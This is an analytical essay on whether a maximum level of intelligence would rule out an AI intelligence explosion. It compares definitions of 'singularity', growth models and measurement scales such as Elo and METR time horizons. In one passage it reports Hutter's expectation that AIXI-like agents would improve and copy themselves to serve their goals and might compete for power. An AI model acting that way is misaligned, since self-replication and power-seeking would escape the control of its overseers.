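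Drew McDermott, the computer scientist whose objection Muehlhauser answered, also argued that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension of the original method is enough to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, and that he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. This answers the objection about any single method, but it is harder to say whether there will always be another method to find, for as many steps as the argument needs.

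The repair makes the task more manageable for both sides. Supporters no longer have to defend the proportionality thesis for every possible mind, but they need reasons to believe it for several dozen steps, most of them taken by designers far more capable than any that exist today. Opponents have to explain why the series would stop within those steps. Chalmers thinks his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on it.

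Chalmers also argues that even if the ceiling is near, and the best possible methods of thinking are only slightly better than ours, machines could still become much faster and more numerous. He thinks a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse.

Such a being would certainly matter, but the example is weaker than it seems as a reply to the objection that intelligence has a ceiling. It fits five years into a second, a speed-up of about 160 million times, which would be possible only if the limits on hardware were very remote. Chalmers's original argument also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so by its definitions a gain in speed alone would not be an intelligence explosion.

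### Would self-design only get us there sooner?

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that there would be no singularity, because a self-improving computer system would run into limits on how big and fast computers can be. He argued that self-design would lead to the same end point, and "we'd just get there a bit faster".

Hawkins is right that self-improvement would not change the end point. If the laws of physics set the limit on intelligence, it is the same for human and machine designers, because a machine that rewrites its own code cannot raise the speed of light or the energy contained in a kilogram of fuel. Self-improvement can change how soon designers reach the limit, and perhaps whether they reach it at all. A finite limit is enough to rule out a finite-time singularity.

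But an intelligence explosion differs from ordinary progress in its speed, so the answer depends on how much faster "a bit faster" is. We can compare an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve that would both double in the first five years if there were no ceiling. To add a ceiling, we multiply the speed of each by 1 − A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling, set here at 1,000,000. The exponential curve then takes about 116 years to reach 90% of the ceiling, and the hyperbolic curve takes 10.

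With K = 2, the exponential curve takes 15.8 years and the hyperbolic one 15.4. The stronger feedback saves only about five months, so "a bit faster" is a fair description here. Hawkins's conclusion would follow if the limits on computers were close to where we started, but the existence of limits doesn't show that they are close.

The Stanford project also quotes Hawkins's prediction that there will be "no single godlike intelligent machine", and that intelligent machines will come in many shapes and sizes, for many different problems. This may well be true, but it doesn't rule out an explosion, because the feedback doesn't require a single machine. A large population of specialised systems, some designing chips and others writing software or running experiments, could improve one another just as well. In Solomonoff's model, a whole research community grew.

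According to the project, Hawkins expects steady improvement limited by time, experience and other finite resources. These limits are a better reason to doubt an intelligence explosion than the existence of a maximum. If each improvement requires years of experience that machines cannot shorten, progress could be slow even when intelligence is far below the maximum.

### Walsh's limits of intelligence

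Walsh argues that, in addition to physical limits, some limits emerge from the complexity of a system. His example is Dunbar's number, which comes from a correlation between the brain size of primates and the usual size of their social groups. For humans, it suggests a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence is also a complex phenomenon, so it may have emergent limits that nobody has discovered yet.

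This suggestion is reasonable, and it would be a mistake to look for limits only in physics. But Dunbar's number is a limit for brains of a certain size. The correlation behind it suggests that the limit rises with brain size, and engineers building bigger computers aren't constrained by the size of a skull. To constrain an intelligence explosion, an emergent limit would have to hold across very different sizes and designs. Walsh doesn't identify such a limit, and he expects the limits on electronic or quantum machines to be much higher than the biological limits of human brains.

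Walsh also accepts that machines might run into such limits whether their improvement "runs away or happens more slowly". The capped hyperbola describes growth that runs away and then meets a limit. His limits argument alone therefore does not rule out runaway growth, and he relies on several other arguments to suggest that it is improbable. In 2016 he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth.

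Walsh's point that the limit need not be far above human intelligence deserves more weight than his examples. Anyone who answers the objection by saying that the limit is high needs evidence for that. But if we don't know how high the limit is, we can't conclude that an explosion is impossible, only that it might be.

Computational limits raise the same issue. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case of them, and Walsh notes that no increase in performance will change this. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord went further and argued that ordinary computers can never produce machines that compute things ordinary computers cannot, and he concluded that AI cannot lead to superintelligence.

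Chalmers replied that a limit on what is computable leaves an enormous range of intelligence below it. If an ordinary computer could in principle do everything a human brain does, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all perform the same kind of computation, despite differing greatly in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the highest intelligence possible with that kind of computation, so machines far more intelligent than Einstein may be possible.

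### Growth without a ceiling can be slow

The absence of a ceiling does not guarantee an explosion either. Suppose a new generation of AI appears every year, and the nth generation adds 1/n to A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2 after one year, 4 after 11 years and 8 after 616 years. A has no ceiling, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... eventually exceeds any number. But A takes 4,550 years to reach 10 and more than 10^42 years to reach 100.

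An example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has the same shrinking gains and reaches a finite-time singularity, but its generations keep getting shorter, whereas each generation here takes a year. The generation times don't need to have a finite sum if the explosion stays finite, but the explosion still has to be fast.

The difference between endless growth and fast growth also came up in a dispute between Hanson and Chalmers. Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because intelligence was already growing from other causes, such as the Flynn effect (the gradual rise in average scores on intelligence tests) and cultural development. He argued that, given enough time, these would produce arbitrarily large increases without AI.

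Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timescale. The Flynn effect adds about three IQ points per decade, so even if it continued for 300 years, it would add only 90 points. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but they would not be as far above us as we are above mice.

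## How does the definition of the singularity change the answer?

Hanson and Chalmers disagreed partly because they had different events in mind, and people arguing about a maximum intelligence do the same. Some definitions of "singularity" can't be met if intelligence has any limit, while others only require that it can double a few more times.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity." The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The strict sense is speed and intelligence going to infinity. The core sense, which lies between these, is an intelligence explosion by the mechanism Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers always uses the word in the core sense, so proving that intelligence can't be infinite does not refute him.

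### Infinity in a finite time

On a fixed scale, any ceiling rules out a singularity in the strict sense, because A would have to exceed it. Hutter also reserves "singularity" for infinite change in a finite time, but he applies the term to any observable quantity. He distinguishes an "intelligence singularity" from a "speed singularity", which is an infinite increase in computing resources.

It helps to specify which quantity a singularity refers to, because a ceiling on one quantity need not limit another. In Hutter's tic-tac-toe world, intelligence stops at perfect play, but the rules don't stop the players' computers from getting faster. Ruling out a speed singularity requires a separate limit on computing. Hutter thinks physics probably provides one. Some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow infinitely many computational steps in a finite time, but modern physics imposes severe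 barriers.

Chalmers and Hutter both think the lack of a true infinity matters little in practice. Chalmers would still find "singularity" a fairly appropriate name for a process that pushed speed and intelligence to their physical limits. Hutter notes that today's computers are extremely far from those limits, so turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would reasonably approximate a true singularity. He adds that engineering difficulties could stop the process much earlier. The result might then look more like one of Hanson's jumps between economic eras, or something less spectacular.

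### A rapid rise to far above human level

Chalmers's core sense of the singularity and Hutter's "intelligence explosion" have a finite target, so a ceiling rules them out only if it is below that target. In Chalmers's rough timetable, superintelligence follows "soon after" the first AI system more intelligent than any human. He takes this to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold rise in intelligence over 30 years, intelligence has to double about every four and a half years.

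In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel use "intelligence explosion" to mean a rise from human-level intelligence to between 100 and 1,000 times that level. They don't deny that the rise might continue, but they think that speculating about what comes after would stretch our present ideas too far.

They define the explosion by a finite factor, but only loosely. They accept that no precise measure of general intelligence extends far beyond the human range, and they also describe the target as a gap like the one between humans and mice or cockroaches. To illustrate a factor of 1,000, they imagine an AI scientist whose whole advantage is speed of thought, and who gets from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. At that speed, a day allows about 2.7 years of human thinking. Einstein took about nine years, so three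 or four days would be more accurate, but the world they describe would be just as strange.

Their explosion begins when an AI system is good enough to work in an AI research laboratory and understand its own design, so we have to measure the ceiling from the level of a capable human researcher. A ceiling 1,000 times above a much weaker system might be only a few times above human level, which would not be enough for an explosion.

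Loosemore and Goertzel are much less strict about speed. They would count even a century-long climb to 1,000 times human level as "an explosion of sorts", because machines that create intelligences more powerful than themselves would be something new. Such a climb needs growth of only about 7% a year, or one doubling per decade. That is not much faster than the 15-year doubling time Hanson estimated for the world economy, and most people would probably not call it an explosion. Whatever the speed, a ceiling below 100 times human level rules out the rise they describe.

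### A future that people cannot foresee

Vinge's definition requires only a point beyond which prediction fails, not infinite growth or growth by a particular factor. He gives the example of science fiction writers, who could once set their fantasies millions of years in the future. Now, he wrote, their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable quite soon. He called the change "an exponential runaway", and exponential growth is finite at any given time.

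Yudkowsky (2007) calls this the Event Horizon school and distinguishes it from the Intelligence Explosion and Accelerating Change schools. The name comes from black holes, where outside observers can see nothing beyond the horizon.

Under this definition, how far above human level the ceiling must be depends on why prediction fails. Vinge distinguishes weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubts that speed alone can replace quality, and asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A ceiling slightly above human level would rule out strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity would still be possible if hardware could get much faster. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, and its plans would be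 hard to predict even if a person could have had each of its thoughts.

Hutter describes a case in which a low ceiling on intelligence would help people understand much faster minds. If there is a maximum and humans are already close to it, which he thinks unlikely, then beyond that point minds can differ only in speed and information. People could record what the fast minds do and follow it in slow motion. But they would understand events only afterwards, and at a millionfold slowdown one day of recording would take about 2,700 years to watch. The recordings would not help people predict events, so Vinge's singularity could still occur.

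A ceiling might also make the long-run future easier to predict. Hutter has an exact mathematical description of AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score. If competition pushes machines towards that maximum, researchers could study mathematically how a society of such agents would behave. He expects, for example, that they would improve themselves, and copy themselves if they believed the copies would serve their goals. Most of these questions are still open, and no real machine could fully match AIXI, but we might know something about where the process ends even if we can't predict the path.

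Vinge also describes a future without a singularity. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed in 1993, computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain. Hardware progress could then level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The machines would be very powerful, but none would "wake up" and there would be no runaway. So a ceiling clearly prevents his singularity only if it is below human level.

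### Doubling at a fixed rate

Others, such as the Accelerating Change school that Chalmers associates with Kurzweil, use "singularity" to mean steady doubling. The strong form of this view is nearly the opposite of Vinge's idea, because it holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves that we can use to make predictions.

Suppose we define a singularity as machine intelligence that doubles at fixed intervals. If intelligence A starts at 1 and the doubling time is D, then A = 2^(t/D) at time t. This growth is exponential, so A is finite at every date. Unlike the strict sense, this definition does not require intelligence to become infinite, whether or not there is a ceiling.

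Whether a ceiling rules out a singularity then depends on how long the doubling must continue. If it must continue forever, any ceiling rules it out. A ceiling at K times the starting level leaves room for log₂ K doublings, so even a ceiling of 10^100 times that level allows only 332.

If the doubling only has to continue for a while, we can count how many doublings fit below the ceiling:

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the start | Doublings | At one a week | At one a year | At 1% growth a year |
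|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 weeks | 3.3 years | 230 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 weeks | 6.6 years | 460 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10 weeks | 10 years | 690 years |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 20 weeks | 20 years | 1,400 years |
| 1 trillion | 39.9 | 40 weeks | 40 years | 2,800 years |

If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, intelligence that doubles every week reaches it in less than five months, which almost anyone would call an explosion. At 1% growth a year, the same rise takes about 1,400 years. The ceiling is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first is an explosion.

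These figures are for growth that stops suddenly at the ceiling. If growth slows gradually instead, so that dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), reaching 90% of the ceiling takes about 3.3 doubling times longer than it would without a ceiling, however high the ceiling is. With a ceiling of a million and an initial doubling time of one week, it takes 23 weeks in total. The growth rate stays within 1% of its starting value for the first 13 doublings, so the doubling rate is almost fixed for most of that time.

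A fixed growth rate is not enough on its own for an explosion. In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten gave the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years, but he does not expect a "wealth explosion" that suddenly makes him unimaginably rich.

Felten then considered a much faster exponential, the growth of computing power. It had grown by about 60% a year for decades, doubling every 18 months, for a total gain of roughly ten billion times. He thought this growth had been very important but hadn't fundamentally changed human existence, because people don't value computing power for its own sake and get sharply diminishing returns when they turn it into things they do value, such as better health.

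If an explosion means a hundredfold rise within a decade, computing power has exploded several times over, since growth of 60% a year multiplies a quantity by about 110 in ten years. These were not intelligence explosions, because computing power is a different quantity from intelligence. A usable definition therefore has to specify what doubles, how long each doubling takes and how much it grows in total.

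Exponential growth also has no natural starting date for a singularity. Its percentage growth rate is constant, and the point where its curve seems to turn upwards depends on how we draw the axes. If doubling at a fixed rate counts as a singularity, the singularity begins whenever the doubling does.

We also have to say whose time we are using. In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, computing speed grows exponentially by the machines' clock but has a finite-time singularity by ours. If speed is capped at a million times its starting value, the machines reach the cap after about 20 doublings, which take 40 years by their clock and just under four by ours.

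Hutter imagines the extreme case of a virtual world that speeds up uniformly. Its inhabitants would notice no change in their own lives, but they would see the outside world slow down. He asks whether an explosion has happened if neither they nor we experience one.

### Progress that speeds up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They contrast this with the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years, so steady doubling is not an explosion by their definition.

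"Acceleration" here means an increase in the percentage growth rate. Felten's savings account also accelerates in absolute terms, since 1% of a larger balance is a larger sum, but its growth rate stays at 1%.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly the growth rate could rise after AI systems take over all AI research. They use the standard model of fully automated research, dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β), where A is software quality, and set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by about 31% and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The growth rate rises tenfold after A doubles log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the tenfold rise takes about 17 months. Progress that would have taken a year at the old pace then takes about five weeks.

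Eight and a half doublings multiply A by about 360, so the ceiling, K, must be at least that many times A's starting value. It must be higher if it slows progress gradually, as in the capped hyperbola. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39(1 − A/K), which peaks when A is 28% of the ceiling, and the peak is ten times the starting rate only if K is at least about 3,000.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

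- AI systems do all the research from the start.
- Research effort grows in proportion to A.
- Neither computing power nor data holds progress back.
- λ and β stay the same throughout.

Chan and colleagues call the second assumption potentially questionable when the gains come from more capable systems rather than more efficient ones. The assumption is natural if A measures how efficiently the software runs, but then none of the AI researchers has to become more intelligent. This kind of acceleration could happen even if no system could become more intelligent than a human expert, and only a limit on efficiency would stop it.

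The λ value of 1.40 is also questionable. In the standard research model, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. If we lower λ to 1 and keep the ratio λ/β the same, the tenfold speed-up needs about 12 doublings, a factor of nearly 4,000, and takes about 23 months.

In general, the factor required for a tenfold acceleration is 10^(1/(λ − β)), which rises quickly as λ − β falls. It is 100,000 when λ − β is 0.2 and ten billion when λ − β is 0.1. If λ is only slightly larger than β, even a fairly high ceiling could therefore prevent the acceleration. If λ is no larger than β, the acceleration never happens, whatever the ceiling.

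Chan and colleagues write that the returns to research must eventually fall below 1 as AI progress runs into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far off those limits are. They leave the exact definition of an explosion to future work, so the tenfold threshold is an illustration.

### Acceleration as A goes to infinity

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also defines the explosion by acceleration, but without a finite threshold. He holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed. With g for the growth rate of A, his condition is

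lim inf (d ln g / d ln A) > 0 as A → ∞.

The expression in brackets is roughly the percentage by which the growth rate rises when A rises by 1%. The "lim inf" condition means that as A goes to infinity, this percentage eventually stays above some fixed positive number. In the equation Chan and colleagues use, the percentage is always 0.39, so the condition holds.

Read literally, the limit definition is not met if A has any ceiling, however high, because A then never goes to infinity. This excludes cases that almost everyone would call explosions. Suppose software quality follows Chan and colleagues' equation until it reaches a billion times its starting level, which takes less than 19 months, and then stops improving. This would not count as an explosion under the limit definition.

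Suppose that A starts with a continuous growth rate of 100% a year, and that the growth rate falls by 0.1% for every 1% rise in A until A reaches 10^30. After that, the growth rate rises by 0.1% for every 1% rise in A. A takes nearly 10,000 years to reach 10^30 and another 10,000 to reach infinity. This counts as an explosion under the definition, although observers would see only a slowdown for the first 10,000 years.

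Tadepalli uses a limit to distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from a temporary rise in the growth rate or a growth rate that settles at a constant. He also gives a local version of the condition, which requires only that the growth rate be rising at the present level of A. This version can hold below a ceiling, but also during a brief spurt.

Tadepalli notes that one could instead define the explosion as a finite-time singularity, and proves that the two definitions agree in his model. They don't agree for every equation. For example, if dA/dt = A(log A)², A reaches infinity in a finite time, but the percentage in his limit condition shrinks towards zero, so the condition fails.

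In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains that modellers use infinite limits, even though they expect A to level off, because this lets them sort patterns of growth into clean classes without choosing a threshold such as 100 or 360. Computer scientists similarly classify algorithms by how their running time grows as inputs get larger without limit, although no input can be larger than the observable universe. Ord hopes that classes which are natural in the ideal case will also be natural in the real one, and says this often works but is not guaranteed.

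Ord adds that such a model only has to fit part of the curve. If A levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a hyperbola might fit the curve only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capability.

So a ceiling contradicts the last part of such a model, where A goes to infinity, but not necessarily the part the modeller wants to use. To apply a result like Tadepalli's to a world with a ceiling, we can replace "as A goes to infinity" with a finite range and require the growth rate to keep rising until A is, say, 1,000 times its starting level. Whether the ceiling prevents that depends on how high it is.

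### The definitions side by side

| What "singularity" or "explosion" means | Who uses it | Does a ceiling rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite intelligence in a finite time | Chalmers (strict sense), Hutter ("intelligence singularity") | Yes, at any height |
| A rapid rise to far above human level | Chalmers (core sense), Hutter ("intelligence explosion") | Only if it is below the target |
| A rise to 100–1,000 times human level, even over a century | Loosemore and Goertzel | Only if it is below 100 times human level |
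| A point beyond which people cannot foresee events | Vinge | Only if it keeps machines from far outthinking people, in speed as well as quality |
| Doubling at a fixed rate for ever | Strong reading of a fixed doubling rate | Yes, at any height |
| Doubling at a fixed rate for a while | Weak reading of a fixed doubling rate | Only if too few doublings fit; 20 need a factor of about a million |
| A tenfold rise in the growth rate | Illustration by Chan and colleagues | Only if it is below about 360 times the start, or 3,000 if it acts gradually |
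| Sustained acceleration as A goes to infinity | Tadepalli | Yes, at any height, if read literally |

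## Does the answer depend on how intelligence is measured?

The answer depends partly on how intelligence is measured. Most definitions of an explosion involve numbers, such as a factor of 100 or a fixed doubling time, and those numbers depend on the scale. Other facts, including whether a maximum exists, are the same on any scale that ranks systems in the same order.

### Order and number

Chalmers's formal definition of a measure requires little more than a ranking of systems. A function measures a capacity, such as intelligence, if it gives one system a higher number than another exactly when that system has more of the capacity. Chalmers adds that one might also want the sizes of the numbers to match degrees of the capacity, but the basic definition doesn't require this. If a scale gives three systems scores of 1, 2 and 3, then scores of 1, 10 and 1,000 would measure the capacity equally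 well under the basic definition.

Whether any system ranks above a certain one depends only on the order of the systems, so the answer is the same on every scale that preserves that order. But whether the scores have an upper limit depends on the scale. Imagine an endless series of systems, each more intelligent than the last, with scores of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. No score ever reaches 1. If we renumber the same systems 1, 2, 3 and so on, the scores have no upper limit.

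This works because the series has no best system. If there is a best system and we give it a finite score, no other system can score higher, whatever scale we use. If there is a best system, scores can be unlimited only if we give it an infinite score or leave it off the scale.

The shape of growth is even easier to change by choosing a different scale. If machines keep improving, we could score each level of intelligence by the number of years they take to reach it, and intelligence would then grow linearly by definition. If we instead used 2 to the power of that number as the score, it would grow exponentially. So the claim that intelligence grows exponentially means little without a reason for using a particular scale.

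Changing the scale used to measure intelligence doesn't change which of two systems ranks higher or when one overtook the other. Suppose a machine overtakes the best human researchers, and three years later its successor solves in an afternoon problems that human researchers had failed to solve for a century. Both events would be real on any scale, and most people would call that an explosion.

Chalmers's definition of superintelligence requires comparing the sizes of gaps in intelligence, not just ranking systems, because the gap from human to machine must be at least as large as the gap from mouse to human. If a mouse scores 1 and a human scores 100, the machine needs at least 199 when gaps are measured as differences, but at least 10,000 when they are measured as ratios. A maximum score of 1,000 would therefore allow superintelligence under the first measure but not the second.

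### Hutter's chess program

Hutter uses chess to show that a maximum can coexist with a singularity. Chess has a best possible strategy. If perfect play has skill I = 1 and a program has skill I = t at time t, the program improves at a constant rate and reaches perfection at t = 1. Scoring programs by 1/(1 − I) instead keeps them all in the same order, but this program's score then grows without limit as t approaches 1.

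| Time, t | Skill, I | Rescaled skill, 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

On the new scale, the program's intelligence follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) and has a finite-time singularity at t = 1. A ceiling therefore rules out a singularity only on scales where the ceiling has a finite value.

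Hutter doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany this singularity, because he finds the original scale more plausible. He argues that a program with skill t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one with skill t, and that a perfect program is only 1,000 times as intelligent as one with skill 0.001, not infinitely more so.

Hutter's reason assumes that equal differences in I are equal differences in intelligence, which is the point in question. He doesn't specify what I measures, so we need to give it a meaning to test his reason. Suppose I is the chance that the program avoids a mistake on any given move, and a game lasts 40 moves. Then "a tiny bit" more skill can matter a lot near the maximum. Raising I from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the chance of a flawless game from 67% to 96%, while the same increase from 0.5 to 0.509 makes no practical difference because the program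 still blunders many times a game.

The gains do run out, though. At I = 0.9999, the program plays 99.6% of its games without a mistake, so perfect play would add only 0.4 percentage points. Meanwhile 1/(1 − I), which on this reading is the average number of moves per mistake, can still rise from 10,000 to infinity. For games of 40 moves, Hutter's conclusion holds, even though his argument for it is too hasty. For a task of a million moves, it would not hold at I = 0.9999, because a program at that level would almost certainly fail and a perfect one would succeed.

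Hutter accepts that among agents close to the theoretical maximum, a tiny advantage on the bounded scale might decide which of them survives or gains power.

### Elo ratings and other logarithmic scales

Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, which Felten called the natural measure of chess skill. In his second post for Princeton CITP, he noted that the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. He concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had apparently produced only linear growth in the output.

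But Elo is a logarithmic scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that a player's rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ignoring draws, a lead of D points gives odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so a lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning.

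Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 50 points a year:

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program, but the rating rises linearly, the odds double about every 2.4 years, and the chance of winning levels off just below 100%. Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is better described as linear or exponential.

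A perfect player can have a finite Elo rating. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a player who moves at random sometimes draws against a perfect player. Elo counts a draw as half a win, so the perfect player's rating lead is finite.

Felten could make his point without treating Elo as the natural scale. Computing power has its own units, so we can ask how much more of it programs needed to overtake each stronger opponent. If each step required multiplying computing power, progress may slow when computing power stops growing exponentially, however we score skill.

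Walsh raises the problem for intelligence in general, observing that exponential growth becomes "merely linear" on a logarithmic scale. He supposes that growth is exponential on some "appropriate and reasonable scale" but doesn't choose one.

Chalmers admits that if his argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure, there is almost certainly another on which it fails, perhaps a logarithmic one. In the earlier series of 10% gains, a hundredfold rise takes 49 steps. If the first system scores 100, its score on a base-10 logarithmic scale is 2 and each step adds only 0.041, so a hundredfold rise on that scale, to 200, takes almost 4,800 steps. A ceiling at a million times the first system's original score is at 8 on the logarithmic scale, only four times the starting score.

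His solution is to allow only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones, so that a high score means intelligence far greater than a human's. That seems fair, since a machine that scored only four times as high as a person on a logarithmic scale could still be far more intelligent. But it means using our intuitions to judge minds far outside the range where we formed those intuitions.

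### Measures that agree about a singularity

The choice of scale affects the shape of growth more than it affects whether there is a finite-time singularity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures goes to infinity by some date, so does the other.

If A goes to infinity at a finite time, so does its logarithm. For example, if A = 1/(1 − t), both go to infinity at t = 1, although the logarithm grows much more slowly and is only about 14 (using natural logarithms) when A is a million. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, and doubly exponential growth into exponential growth, but it can't remove a singularity. So we can determine whether a process has a singularity without settling whether A or log A is the better measure.

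One of Hutter's two chess scales stops at 1, while the other goes to infinity. Ord gives an example from engineering that compares reliability, the percentage of tasks a system gets right, with the mean time between failures, which is how long the system runs on average before it makes a mistake. A system that fails once in 10 tasks is 90% reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. A system that never fails has the maximum reliability of 100% and an infinite mean time between failures.

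This would be an ordinary event, at least for easy enough tasks. Ord calls it a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was an artefact of the coordinates, unlike the singularity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes. The infinite time between failures likewise disappears if we measure reliability instead.

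Efficiency, which many models of self-improving AI track, might have the same problem. An AI system with unlimited effective computing power could solve a great many problems. But much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord is not convinced that current methods would master tasks without such a check. If they didn't, efficiency could go to infinity while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking. To infer a singularity in intelligence from one in efficiency, a modeller also has to show that the two measures are similar.

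### METR's time horizon

A widely used measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. They estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

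The horizon is expressed in the hours a human would take to do a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures how difficult the task is, not how long the AI works on it.

Ord describes the time horizon as somewhat like a mean time between failures, and a simple model shows why. If an AI system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of h per hour of human work, it completes a task that takes a human t hours with probability e^(−ht), so its 50% horizon is about 0.69/h. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and the horizon is infinite if the error rate is zero.

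Some forecasters expect an infinite horizon. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a forecasting model in which each doubling of the horizon is, by default, 8% easier than the last. If each doubling also takes 8% less time, infinitely many doublings take only 12.5 times as long as the first. The forecast is very sensitive to this assumption, and making every doubling equally hard moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

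The argument for an infinite time horizon is that AI will eventually be able to do any task a human can, however long, probably with a success rate above 80%. The post's counterargument is that if every step carries some chance of an unrecoverable mistake, a long enough task will produce one, so the horizon stays finite. Which argument is right depends on why AI systems fail at long tasks. Longer tasks tend to be harder as well as having more steps, and the time horizon doesn't separate these two causes of failure.

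A system with an infinite horizon would still not be infinitely intelligent. Ord points out that it might be unable to keep learning on the job or might lack creativity, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

Equal multiples of the horizon aren't equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It estimates how hard each task was for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, then compares that with the time people needed. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

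As an alternative, they suggest an ability score taken from exam statistics. It works much like Elo, with tasks as the opponents. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. After a change of units, these scores nearly match the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The exponential growth in hours therefore corresponds to roughly linear growth in ability, as with chess programs.

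The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Six months earlier, METR had estimated that an Anthropic model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's software tasks.

### When a test runs out

The 16-hour figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview shows the opposite problem, a measure that reaches its limit before ability does. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the margin of error ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The range for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI commented that the new model was clearly better than its predecessors, but it was hard to tell by how much.

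METR responded by adding longer tasks in November 2026, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did worse at work requiring judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

A test scored as a percentage has a maximum score. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified that result, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

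Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup, so a better model could not score higher. If we reported the odds of success instead, Astra's score would be infinite. Neither score measures how close Astra is to a maximum of intelligence.

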